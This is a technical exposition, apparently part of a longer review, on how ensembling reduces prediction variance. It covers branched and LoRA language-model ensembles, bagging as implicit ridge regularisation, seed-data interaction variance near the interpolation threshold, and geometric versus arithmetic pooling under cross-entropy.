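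They did not test data order entirely by itself, but one experiment comes close. Pairs of models that shared their starting weights and the first 0.5% of training, then read the remaining data in different orders, had 90% to 95% of the spread of fully independent pairs. So in these models, as in the image classifiers, either source alone gives nearly the full effect.

### Members that share their early training

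Independent members are expensive, because each needs a full training run. A cheaper method is late branching, in which one parent model trains for a while and several copies then continue separately. To measure what this costs in spread, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched models after b bytes of training text per parameter and ended all runs at T = 200. Each branch kept the parent's weights and optimiser state and read the same remaining text in a new order. If R is the spread of a branched pair divided by that of an independent pair, the share of spread lost is approximately

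1 − R ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445.

| Shared training, b/T | Spread lost, by the formula | Spread lost, measured at five model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |

The formula was fitted to results on recent web pages, while the measured figures come from held-out text of the kind used in training. A separate fit to the held-out text gave nearly the same curve.

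Because the exponent is close to one half, the loss of spread rises steeply at first. Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread and saves a pair only a quarter of its training compute. Larger ensembles save more but still give less spread for their compute than independent runs. Training eight members that branch halfway takes as much compute as 4.5 full runs. The spread of K similar members is roughly 1 − 1/K of its value for a very large ensemble, so these eight would reach about 0.37 × 7/8, or 32%, of the spread of unlimited independent members. Two independent members reach 50% with the compute of two runs. The 32% estimate assumes that the result for pairs holds for every pair in the larger ensemble.

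The formula seems to conflict with another of Summers and Dinneen's results, though the gap may be smaller than it looks. They trained image classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the random choices differ, and accuracy varied nearly as much as if the choices had differed from the start. When runs share the first tenth of training, the formula gives a 31% loss of spread. But the spread behaves more like a variance, and Summers and Dinneen measured a standard deviation, which falls by only 17% when the variance falls by 31%.

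The law was fitted only to models with about 3 million to 170 million parameters, with one parent and one independent run for comparison at each size. At b = T the members are identical, so the loss should be 100%, but the formula gives 86%. Checks at other training lengths suggested that the loss depends on b and T separately, not only on their ratio. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues leave open why the loss follows a power law.

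They also tried to recover the lost spread by rewarding a branch for disagreeing with its parent. At full strength the reward raised the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual members worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain from the added spread.

### LoRA members

Ensemble members share even more when they are built with LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model's weights and trains only a small correction to some of them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the parent models at b = 125 and trained pairs of these corrections on the remaining text. The pairs had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that branched at the same point and trained all their weights, and only about 9% to 18% of the spread of fully independent models. Larger corrections improved the individual models, but even with the largest, the pairs had less than half the spread of the branches that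 trained all their weights. At every correction size tested, the averaged LoRA pair had a higher loss than a single model that continued training all its weights.

The LoRA runs used a different optimiser and a learning rate tuned only on the smallest model, so the small size of the corrections may not be the only cause. The baseline also matters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that another group reported favourable diversity for LoRA ensembles in classification, but that group compared them with members fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model. This baseline leaves out the variance due to the pretraining seed, which an ensemble can average away only if its members are pretrained independently.

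## What averaging removes and what it leaves

For K members with independent seeds O₁, …, O_K, the ensemble's prediction at an input x is

F = (1/K) [f(x; S, O₁) + … + f(x; S, O_K)].

For a fixed training set S, the members' predictions are independent draws with mean m(S) and variance Var_O(f | S). Their average F has the same mean, but its variance is Var_O(f | S)/K.

### The error of K members

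The split that separated noise, bias and variance for a single model needs only one more step:

F − y = (F − m(S)) + (m(S) − f̄) + (f̄ − ȳ) + (ȳ − y).

Square both sides and average over training sets, seeds and outcomes. The cross-products vanish as before, because F − m(S) averages to zero over the seeds for every training set. This leaves

E[(F − y)²] = noise + squared bias + sampling variance + (optimisation variance)/K.

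Only the last term depends on K. Averaging does not change the bias, because F has the same overall mean as a single member, and it does not change the sampling variance, because every member uses the same S. The formula assumes that the members' seeds are fully independent, which is not true when members share a pretrained checkpoint.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.03, the sampling variance 0.02 and the optimisation variance 0.04. The error above the noise is then 0.05 + 0.04/K.

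| Members | Error above noise | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.054 | 90% |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 100% |

The second member lowers the error by 0.02, the third by about 0.007 and the tenth by less than 0.0005. More seeds only bring F closer to m(S), whose own error depends on the data and the training method. Lowering the error below 0.05 would take more data or a different method.

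The 1/K rule also holds for a fixed data set S. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) derives it for random-feature models, where an ensemble's error is a constant plus the variance over the random features divided by K. The constant is the error of m(S), so it includes both the bias and the effect of the particular sample. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the constant dominated the error, and adding data or features usually helped more than adding ensemble members.

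Since the formula has only two unknowns, the errors at two ensemble sizes determine the rest of the curve. If R₁ is the average error of single members and R₂ the average error of pairs, an infinitely large ensemble would have error 2R₂ − R₁. In the example this is 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05. *Asymptotically free sketched ridge ensembles* (Patil and LeJeune, 2023) calls this the "ensemble trick" and uses it to estimate the error of a large model from small ones that need less compute.

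Another identity gives the gain from averaging. Because the deviations f(x; S, Oₖ) − F sum to zero over the members, the members' average squared error minus the squared error of F equals their average squared distance from F. This difference, the spread, has an expected value of (1 − 1/K) times the optimisation variance, or 0.03 for four members in the example. Sollich and Krogh (1995) point out in *Learning with ensembles* that an experimenter can estimate the spread from unlabelled inputs.

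### The correlation between members

Work on ensembles of decision trees usually states the same result in terms of correlation. If each member's prediction has variance v and any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/K.

To match this with the error formula, take two members trained on the same S. Their seeds are independent, so for a fixed S the expected product of their deviations from f̄ is (m(S) − f̄)². Averaging over training sets gives their covariance, which is therefore the sampling variance. Hence

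ρ = (sampling variance)/(total variance),

ρv is the sampling variance, and (1 − ρ)v is the optimisation variance. In the example ρ is 0.02/0.06, or one third. The members are correlated only because they share a training set that could have been different. If S is fixed, their predictions at x are independent.

Lower correlation between members improves an ensemble only if the members' own errors rise by less than their disagreement does. If the optimisation variance in the example doubled to 0.08, ρ would fall from 0.33 to 0.2, but the limit for a large ensemble would still be 0.05 and every finite ensemble would be worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding members for disagreeing, but the members' errors rose at least as much as their disagreement did.

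### Why the best member is not the best single model

Optimisation variance adds fully to the error of a single model but hardly at all to that of a large ensemble, so the best settings for the two are different. Suppose a weaker ridge penalty changes the example's squared bias to 0.005, its sampling variance to 0.025 and its optimisation variance to 0.08. The error of a single model rises from 0.09 to 0.11. An ensemble of two has an error of 0.07 under either penalty. With four members, the weaker penalty lowers the error from 0.06 to 0.05, and the limit for large ensembles falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

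Sollich and Krogh proved a result of this kind for linear models. Their targets were a linear function of random inputs plus noise of variance σ², and each model minimised its squared training error plus a ridge penalty of strength λ. For a single model the best penalty is λ = σ². In one of their cases there are as many examples as weights, the linear function has variance 1, and σ² is 0.2. By their formulas, a single model's error, beyond the noise, is then 0.358 at the best penalty and 0.467 at λ = 0.05, which is too weak to prevent overfitting.

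Linear models trained with the same penalty on the same data are identical, so Sollich and Krogh made the members differ by training each on a random part of the data. With λ = 0.05, a large ensemble does best when each member leaves out 27% of the examples. Each member's error then rises to 0.552, but the ensemble's error falls to 0.358, the same as the best single model's. With λ = 0.3, which is stronger than the best penalty, leaving out examples only raises the ensemble's error. Large ensembles therefore do best with members that overfit.

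The ensemble in this example only matches the best single model, because the training itself is not random. Sollich and Krogh also added random noise to the weight updates, as a crude model of training nonlinear networks. With this noise, an ensemble of ten could do significantly better than the best single model. But when the noise was large, leaving out training examples no longer helped the ensemble, because its members already differed enough.

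Another ensemble had ten members with penalties spread from 0.001 to 1. A plain average of them did worse than the best single model. With averaging weights chosen to minimise the ensemble's error, the ensemble came close to the best single model without training noise and beat it with some noise, at every level of label noise plotted. Weighting the members this way is useful when the right penalty is unknown.

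In the random-feature model, Ruben and colleagues prove that adding members always lowers the error if the ridge penalty is retuned for each ensemble size. They also caution that more accurate members do not necessarily give a more accurate average, so it makes sense to choose the penalty by the whole ensemble's validation error. Recent experiments with language models also support using less regularised members.

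### What resampling can and cannot remove

Averaging would also reduce the sampling variance if the members had independent training sets. An ensemble normally has only one training set, S. Bagging is meant to imitate independent sets by drawing a new bootstrap resample of S for each member, but if S happens to contain too many warm days, most of its resamples will too.

When the predictor is simply the average of a sample S of n numbers, each with variance σ², bagging removes only the variance that its own resampling adds. The average of one bootstrap resample has a variance of about 2σ²/n, half from the draw of S and half from the resampling. Averaging over many resamples removes the second half and gives the average of S itself, with variance σ²/n.

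Bagging can reduce variance further when the training method reacts strongly to small changes in the data. A large bagged ensemble approaches b(S), the average prediction over all resamples of S and all seeds. Like m(S), b(S) depends on the training set, but it may vary less from one training set to another. This reduction comes from changing the training method, which usually adds some bias because each member is trained on fewer distinct examples.

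Splitting S into K separate parts and training one member on each would make the members' data sets independent, but each member would have only n/K examples. Patil, Du and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Bagging in overparameterized learning*, compared this with training members on overlapping random subsets, for linear models with and without a ridge penalty. Both methods could improve on a single fit to all the data when the subset size was well chosen, but overlapping subsets always did at least as well as separate ones.

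Resampling also helps with evaluation, because each example can be used to test the members that were not trained on it. Sollich and Krogh use left-out examples in this way to estimate the ensemble's error while still using all the data for training.

### Subsampling as a ridge penalty

Linear models show exactly what averaging over subsets does. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019), in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, gave each member a random subset of the features and fitted it by least squares without any penalty. They assumed independent Gaussian features. Their formulas are simple when there are as many features as examples and the noise has the same variance as the true signal. The best choice is then to give each member 38% of the features, and K members have an error above the noise of

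0.618 + 1/K.

A single member has an error of 1.618, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A large ensemble reaches 0.618, the same error as the best ridge regression on all the features. LeJeune and colleagues prove that the ensemble and ridge errors are equal for any ratio of features to examples and any noise level.

If each member also gets a random half of the examples, the error becomes about 0.618 + 5.24/K. The limit is the same, but ten members now have an error of 1.14 instead of 0.72. In general, as long as each member has fewer features than examples, dropping examples only slows the approach to the limit. LeJeune and colleagues report that both bias and variance fall as K grows. This is consistent with the error formula because they define bias for a particular draw of the feature subsets, so part of what they call bias is variance over training randomness in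 the terms used here.

Patil and LeJeune extend the result to correlated features. Each member of their ensemble is fitted to a small number of random mixtures of the features. A large ensemble of these unpenalised fits can reproduce ridge regression with any positive penalty, and the number of mixtures per member determines which penalty.

Dropping examples has a lasting effect when the members are over-parameterised. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, studied ridgeless fits to random subsets of k examples out of n. When there are p uncorrelated features of equal variance and k is smaller than p, their equations reduce to a short formula. A large ensemble of such fits behaves like a single ridge regression on all n examples with the penalty

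λ = (p/k − p/n)(1 − k/p),

where λ multiplies the sum of squared weights and the other part of the loss is the mean squared error. With 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, members trained on 500 examples each act together like a ridge penalty of (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. With 800 examples each, the penalty is only 0.05.

The best subset size depends on the noise. If p = n and the noise variance is 0.2 times the signal variance, the best penalty is 0.2, which requires subsets with 64% of the examples. If the two variances are equal, the best penalty is 1 and the subsets should contain only 38%. Ordinary bagging can't be tuned this way, because each bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the examples, which for p = n amounts to a penalty of about 0.21 whatever the noise.

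Patil and Du do not assume in their proofs that the true relationship is linear. They found close agreement on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of 100 linear models, and the same pattern in tests with random features, for which they offer only a conjecture. *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators* (2024) extends the theory of subsampling to fits that minimise the sum of the absolute weights, and also finds benefits in the over-parameterised range.

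The equivalence explains when bagging improves linear models. Patil and colleagues found the largest gains near the interpolation threshold, where the variance of an unpenalised fit peaks. The best subsets always had fewer examples than features, even when the full data set had more examples than features. Training on a smaller subset moves each member past the threshold, where its fit is more stable, and averaging removes much of the remaining variance. But Patil and Du show that the best large ensemble of ridgeless fits has the same error as the best single ridge regression, so bagging offers little to someone who has already tuned the ridge penalty.

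### Bagging deep networks

Bagging has mostly been unhelpful in experiments with neural networks. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) compared ensembles that used bagging with ensembles that relied on random starting weights alone, using four image classifiers per ensemble on CIFAR and five on the much larger ImageNet. Every ensemble beat a single network, but the bagged ones gained less, and their members were worse individually. The share of images that at least one member classified correctly was almost the same with and without bagging, which suggests that confident mistakes by some members were making the average worse.

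*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), the paper that made deep ensembles popular, reported that bagging "deteriorated performance" and trained every ensemble member on the full data. It recommended bagging for methods with no randomness of their own, such as those with a single best solution.

The loss of distinct examples can explain why bagged ensembles do worse, but not why resampling adds nothing useful once that loss is accounted for. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and found that bootstrap ensembles still gave no benefit over simpler baselines.

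Sollich and Krogh's linear model offers a possible reason. Networks already differ from seed to seed, as their noisy linear models did, so in a small ensemble extra variation from the data adds more error than it removes. Networks with well-tuned weight decay and data augmentation may also not need the extra regularisation that subsampling provides. Similarly, Dern and colleagues note that bagging can harm deep ensembles but helps under-parameterised ones almost universally.

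Later papers repeat the advice against bagging. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that a bagged ensemble may do worse than one network trained on all the data, and *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) again gives the smaller number of distinct examples as the reason. Both rely on the earlier experiments for this point, so they add little new evidence.

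Nixon and colleagues also used small ensembles on tasks with little label noise, whereas in theory subsampling helps linear models most when the labels are noisy, the members are under-regularised and the ensemble is large. A fair test for neural networks would tune the regularisation and the subset size together for each ensemble size.

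## Variance that data and training randomness produce together

Suppose a model's prediction at some input is A × B, where the seed determines A and the training set determines B. If A and B are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction has mean 0 and variance E[A²]E[B²] = 1.

The split into optimisation and sampling variance assigns all of this variance to the seed. With the training set fixed, the average over seeds is 0 for every B, so the sampling variance is 0. The variance over seeds is B², which averages to 1 over training sets, so the optimisation variance is 1. Conditioning on the seed first assigns all the variance to the data instead, because the average over training sets is 0 for every A, and the variance over training sets is A², which also averages to 1.

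Averaging gives no reason to prefer either answer. An ensemble of K seeds on one training set replaces A with an average whose variance is 1/K, which reduces the prediction's variance to 1/K. Averaging K models trained with the same seed on independent training sets does the same to B, so the prediction's variance again falls to 1/K.

Neal and colleagues presented their split as one of several ways to separate the two sources. Adlam and Pennington object that claims about what causes the variance then depend on an arbitrary choice of what to condition on, and they propose a decomposition that treats all sources alike.

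### Seed part, data part and interaction

For two sources, the decomposition is

V_O = Var(E[f | O]),

V_S = Var(E[f | S]),

V_SO = Var(f) − V_O − V_S.

The seed part V_O is the variance over seeds of the prediction averaged over training sets. The data part V_S is the sampling variance as already defined. What remains is the interaction variance V_SO. Since the total is also the sum of the optimisation and sampling variances,

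optimisation variance = V_O + V_SO.

Conditioning on the seed first would instead add V_SO to the data part, so the optimisation part would be V_O alone. In the A × B example, V_O and V_S are both 0 and V_SO is 1.

The temperature forecasts of 11 and 15 on one training set and 9 and 13 on the other show no interaction, because changing the seed adds 4 degrees on either training set. V_O is 4 and V_S is 1. If the second training set instead gives 11 with both seeds, the total variance is 3. The averages for the two training sets are then 13 and 11, and those for the two seeds are 11 and 13, so V_S and V_O are both 1. The remaining 1 is interaction, which arises because the seed now changes the forecast on only one training set.

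Statisticians know this method as the analysis of variance, or ANOVA. The interaction can never be negative, because

V_SO = ¼ E[(f(S, O) + f(S′, O′) − f(S, O′) − f(S′, O))²],

where S′ and O′ are fresh, independent draws. Any effect of the data alone or the seed alone cancels inside the bracket. The formula also describes an experiment, which is to train four models by combining two training sets with two seeds. The nested design described earlier, with fresh seeds for each training set, cannot separate V_O from V_SO because no seed appears on more than one training set.

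V_O may well be small for deep networks. Jordan found that changing only the first batch of data altered a long run about as much as changing the seed. Two long runs that start from the same weights but use different training sets may therefore have little in common. If so, nearly all of the optimisation variance is interaction.

### Deriving the parts for three sources

The training inputs X, the noise ε in their labels, and the seed are the three sources of randomness in a trained model's prediction. Adlam and Pennington split the prediction's variance into parts, each involving one or more of these sources. They define the parts so that, for any group of sources, the parts involving only sources in that group sum to the variance that remains after averaging the prediction over all the other sources.

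Write U for this remaining variance, with the group as a subscript. U_Xε, for example, is the sampling variance. For single sources the rule gives V_O = U_O, V_X = U_X and V_ε = U_ε. For the seed and the inputs it gives U_OX = V_O + V_X + V_OX, and the other pairs work in the same way, so

V_OX = U_OX − U_O − U_X,

V_Oε = U_Oε − U_O − U_ε,

V_Xε = U_Xε − U_X − U_ε.

With all three sources in the group, U_OXε is the total variance and equals the sum of all seven parts. Subtracting the six parts above leaves

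V_OXε = U_OXε − U_OX − U_Oε − U_Xε + U_O + U_X + U_ε.

The rule provides seven equations for seven unknowns, so the solution is unique, and Adlam and Pennington prove that no part is negative. Deriving the formulas is safer than copying them, because in the published version of their paper the expressions for V_Oε and V_OXε each contain the pair X, ε where the rule requires O, ε.

In the two-source decomposition, the data part V_S is V_X + V_ε + V_Xε, and the interaction V_SO is V_OX + V_Oε + V_OXε.

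### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Adlam and Pennington calculated all seven parts for random-feature regression. Their inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries, the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and n, d and the number of features p grow together in fixed proportions. In this limit the model can learn only the linear part of any target, and the rest acts as extra label noise, so assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it seems.

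Without a ridge penalty, the bias falls as the model widens until the interpolation threshold at p = n, then stays constant, because its formula depends on the smaller of p and n. At the threshold, only V_OX and V_OXε grow without bound. V_OX does not involve label noise, so test error peaks even when every label is correct. V_OXε is proportional to the noise variance and makes the peak higher.

V_ε and V_Oε are zero at every width because the effect of a label error on the prediction at x averages to zero over all possible positions of that label's input. If the fifth label is too high by 0.3, for example, the prediction may go up or down depending on where the fifth input lies.

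Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, reached similar conclusions for a simpler network whose formulas are short enough to write out. The network replaces the d inputs with p random combinations of them, with p no larger than d, and fits a ridge regression to these. The seed determines the combinations, which are at right angles to one another. Let α² be the variance of the true function and σ² the variance of the label noise. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, their results for n < p ≤ d reduce to

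squared bias = α²(1 − n/d)²,

V_X = α²(n/d)(1 − n/d),

V_Xε = σ²n/(d − n),

V_O = α²(1 − p/d)n²/(pd),

V_OX = α²(1 − p/d)[n/(p − n) − n²/(pd)],

V_OXε = σ²[n/(p − n) − n/(d − n)].

Only V_OX and V_OXε have p − n in a denominator, so only they diverge as p approaches n. The squared bias, V_X and V_Xε do not depend on p. The table gives the values for 100 examples, 400 inputs, α² = 1 and σ² = 0.1.

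| Part | p = 110 | p = 200 | p = 300 | p = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| V_X | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| V_Xε | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| V_O | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| V_OX | 7.09 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0 |
| V_OXε | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Error above the noise | 9.00 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

At p = 400 the combinations carry the same information as the original inputs, so the seed has no effect.

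A conference reviewer of Adlam and Pennington's paper noted that the interaction terms seemed to dominate only in a narrow region around the threshold. The width of that region depends on the setting. In this example, the interaction terms are still the largest part of the variance at twice the threshold, where they total 0.50, but at three times the threshold they total 0.12, less than the data part at 0.22.

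Lin and Dobriban write that they do not fully understand why the interaction is so large. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, partly explain this for random features. At p = n the model has just enough weights to fit every label exactly, including the noise and a noise-like disturbance from the nonlinear features. Adding more features spreads both over more weights.

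Linear algebra can explain why the resulting error depends jointly on the seed and the data. At p = n the fit solves n equations in n unknowns, and such a system is usually nearly singular, so small disturbances in some direction produce huge weights. That direction depends on both the features and the training inputs. If either changes, the large error moves to other inputs or reverses its sign, so averaging over either one cancels it, as in the A × B example.

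A ridge penalty limits the weights directly, so it also removes the peak. In Lin and Dobriban's model the best penalty for a single network is (d/n)(1 − p/d + σ²/α²). With this penalty the errors in the table's last row become 0.95, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78. At p = 200 the interaction falls from 0.50 to 0.04, while the squared bias rises from 0.56 to 0.81.

Some peaks in the variance are not pure interaction effects. Adlam and Pennington repeated their calculation for a lazy network that trains both layers. Such a network has many more parameters than hidden units, so it is already far past the interpolation threshold at n hidden units. Near that width, V_O, V_OX and V_OXε each have a finite peak. Averaging over many data sets would not remove the peak in V_O.

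Correlated inputs can also change which parts of the variance are largest. When Lin and Dobriban simulated inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, V_OX was still the largest part. At a correlation of 0.9, the largest parts were V_Xε, which does not involve the seed, and V_OXε.

### Averaging over seeds and independent data sets

Suppose someone has M independent training sets of n examples each, trains a model on every one of them with each of K seeds, and averages all KM predictions. Adlam and Pennington show that the error is

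noise + squared bias + V_O/K + V_S/M + V_SO/(KM).

The interaction variance falls fastest because every combination of seed and training set contributes a new interaction value. With a single training set, the formula reduces to the earlier ensemble formula, in which the optimisation variance V_O + V_SO shrinks as 1/K.

If the number of models KM is fixed, the interaction term is fixed too, and only V_O/K + V_S/M is left to minimise. The best ratio is

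M/K = V_S/V_O.

In the example above, this ratio is 1.3 at p = 110, 3.5 at p = 200 and 10.6 at p = 300. Wider models have less variance from the seed alone, so they benefit more from additional data sets than from additional seeds.

The formula assumes that each seed is used on all M training sets. A fresh seed for every model costs nothing extra and lowers the error to

noise + squared bias + V_S/M + (V_O + V_SO)/(KM).

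At p = 200, with seven training sets and two models on each, the remaining variance is 0.099 with shared seeds and 0.072 with fresh ones. With fresh seeds, the variance for a given number of models is lowest when every model has its own training set.

Adlam and Pennington call averaging over training sets "bagging", but their formula requires independent data sets, whereas ordinary bagging resamples a single one. The variance due to that data set can remain after averaging over resamples, as the earlier example of a sample average showed. Their result that averaging over data removes the peak may therefore not hold for ordinary bagging.

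Independent data sets are also expensive to collect, and someone with M of them could train one model on all Mn examples. d'Ascoli and colleagues studied dividing one training set into equal parts and training a model with its own seed on each. They compared two models trained on separate halves with two trained on all the data. In the limit of very wide models, splitting was worse when the signal was ten times as strong as the label noise and better when the two were equally strong. Splitting helps when labels are noisy because the two halves have independent label noise, which averages out.

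### One peak under different names

d'Ascoli and colleagues split the variance of the random-feature model in a fixed order. They first remove the variance due to label noise, then the variance due to the seed, which they call initialisation variance, and finally the variance due to the inputs, which they call sampling variance. They conclude that the peak comes entirely from noise and initialisation, which seems to contradict the conclusion that it comes from interactions.

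The two accounts agree once their terms are matched, which Adlam and Pennington do in an appendix. The initialisation variance is V_O + V_OX, the sampling variance is V_X, and the noise variance is the sum of the four parts that contain ε. The initialisation and noise variances, the two terms with a peak, therefore each contain one of the diverging interactions.

Lin and Dobriban work out the sums for all possible orders. Applied to the example at p = 110, three of these orders give quite different answers for the same network:

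| Order of removal | Label noise | Seed | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, seed, inputs | 1.00 | 7.25 | 0.19 |
| Noise, inputs, seed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 7.27 |
| Inputs, noise, seed | 0 | 0.16 | 8.27 |

The top row uses the order of d'Ascoli and colleagues. Each row sums to a total variance of about 8.4, but the seed accounts for most of it in one row and very little in the others. Label noise is a misleading name for most of the 1.00 listed under it, because averaging over enough seeds removes 0.97 of it.

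A reviewer of Adlam and Pennington's paper pointed out that the earlier papers had made no mistake and only defined their terms differently. The criticism is fair because the terms in each ordered split do add up to the total variance. The problem arises only when a reader assumes that a term's name identifies the cause of the variance.

The three groups used different mathematics, which makes their agreement more convincing. Adlam and Pennington used random matrix theory for Gaussian features, and Lin and Dobriban proved their results for orthogonal features. D'Ascoli and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but their formulas closely matched simulations with 200 inputs. They found that the peak grows in proportion to 1/(p/n − 1) near the threshold, which equals the factor n/(p − n) in the formulas above.

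### Which statements about ensembles survive

The error formula for K members does not depend on how one labels the variance. An ensemble holds the training set fixed, so it averages over everything that changes with the seed, including the interaction. As K grows, its error still approaches the squared bias plus the sampling variance. In the example that limit is 0.78 at every width from 110 to 400, so a large ensemble has no peak in this range. A small ensemble still has one, since the error with ten members at p = 110 is 0.78 + 8.22/10 = 1.60.

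Ensembling also removes the peak in some nearly lazy neural networks. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged 20 five-layer networks trained on a simplified two-class version of CIFAR-10. When they kept the networks close to the lazy case, the ensemble's error was roughly flat beyond the interpolation threshold, while single networks had a clear peak there. When they let the weights move further from their starting values, the ensemble's error was lowest near the threshold and rose as the networks widened.

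Ridge penalties also reduce the interaction, so ensembling improves regularised models less. At p = 200, a large ensemble lowers the error from 1.35 to 0.78 without a penalty, but only from 0.90 to 0.85 when each member uses the penalty that is best for a single model.

The two-part split counts the interaction between data and seed as optimisation variance, so it favours the seed when the two sources are compared. Neal and colleagues still found that sampling variance was the larger part in wide networks, and counting the interaction as sampling variance would only have widened the gap. Jain and Bates found a larger seed part on all four of their tasks, but this result is less secure because their entropy-based measure also fixes the training set first and so includes joint effects in the seed part. Their ensembles can still average that part away, though the data may contribute as much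 to it as the seed does.

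## The same split for classification and language-model losses

A classifier or a language model gives a probability to each class or each possible next token. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gave to the outcome y that occurred. This loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Users often care more about the error rate, the share of inputs on which the model's most probable class is wrong. The error formula for K members applies to neither cross-entropy nor error rate, because its derivation relies on squared error.

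### Where the squared-error argument breaks

The squared error (f − y)² expands to f² − 2fy + y². Only the middle term contains both the prediction f and the outcome y. It is proportional to f, so its average over the members is −2Fy, where F is the members' average prediction. The ensemble's loss contains the same term. Subtracting the ensemble's loss from the members' average loss cancels both this term and y², so the spread does not depend on y.

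Cross-entropy depends on the value of log q at the outcome y, and the average of several logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. The terms containing y therefore cancel if the ensemble averages its members' log-probabilities, but not if it averages their probabilities.

There are thus two natural ways to combine K members with predictions q₁, …, q_K. Arithmetic pooling averages their probabilities:

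q_A(y) = (1/K) [q₁(y) + … + q_K(y)].

Geometric pooling averages their log-probabilities and rescales the result:

q_G(y) = (1/Z) exp{(1/K) [log q₁(y) + … + log q_K(y)]},

where Z is the sum of the exponential over all classes, so that the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Averaging the members' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, gives the same result, because a member's logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant shared by all classes.

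### The gain from geometric pooling

Taking minus the logarithm of the geometric formula gives

−log q_G(y) = (average member loss) + log Z.

The gain from pooling is therefore −log Z, whatever the true class y is. Z is at most 1 because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the gain is never negative.

The gain also measures disagreement. The KL divergence KL(p‖q), the sum over classes of p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)], is the extra loss from predicting q when the outcomes follow p. Averaged over the members, the divergence from the pool is

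(1/K) Σₖ KL(q_G‖qₖ) = Σ_y q_G(y) {log q_G(y) − (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ(y)}.

By the definition of q_G, the expression in braces equals −log Z for every class. The pool's probabilities sum to 1, so the whole sum is −log Z, and

average member loss = pool's loss + mean KL divergence from pool to members.

The last term is the spread under geometric pooling, and it corresponds to the average squared distance from F. This spread is the main measure Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use for disagreement between language models, and it shrinks only slowly as those models get larger.

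Suppose two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The arithmetic pool gives it 0.70. For the geometric pool, the unscaled values are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224. They sum to Z = 0.894, so the first class gets 0.75 and the gain is −log 0.894 = 0.112 nats.

| True class | Average member loss | Geometric pool's loss | Gain | Arithmetic pool's loss | Gain |
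|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.399 | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| Second | 1.498 | 1.386 | 0.112 | 1.204 | 0.294 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded losses. Both pools beat the average member whichever class is true, but the arithmetic pool gains much more when the confident member is wrong. The geometric pool has the lower expected loss if the first class occurs more than about 73% of the time on such inputs. Otherwise, the arithmetic pool does.

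The difference can be larger when one member is very confident. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, the geometric pool gives it about 0.01, a loss of 4.6 nats, while the arithmetic pool gives it 0.25, a loss of 1.4 nats.

### Bias and variance for cross-entropy

The same identity holds for an average over all possible training runs. Let q̊ be the geometric pool of every prediction that the training method could produce at x, over all training sets and all seeds. If p lists the true class probabilities at x, the expected cross-entropy is

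H(p) + KL(p‖q̊) + E[KL(q̊‖q)].

The entropy H(p) is the noise, the second term is the bias and the third is the variance. As with squared error, the variance does not depend on the labels. Heskes derived this form in 1998. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025), a note that first appeared in 2013, gives a short proof for a family of losses called Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is the gap, measured at the label, between a convex function and its tangent drawn at the prediction. The function q² gives squared error, and the negative entropy gives the KL divergence.

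Every loss in this family has a scale on which ordinary averaging works. For two classes under cross-entropy, that scale is the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)]. In the example, the odds are 9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

The split into optimisation and sampling variance carries over too. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, build on Pfau's result to prove general laws of total expectation and variance. Let g(S) be the geometric pool of infinitely many seeds trained on S, the counterpart of m(S). The law of total expectation becomes the statement that pooling g(S) geometrically over all training sets gives q̊. The law of total variance becomes

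E[KL(q̊‖q)] = E_S[E_O KL(g(S)‖q)] + E_S[KL(q̊‖g(S))].

The first term on the right is the optimisation variance and the second is the sampling variance. For a fixed S, applying the pooling identity to outcomes drawn from q̊ gives E_O KL(q̊‖q) = KL(q̊‖g(S)) + E_O KL(g(S)‖q). Averaging over training sets then gives the law.

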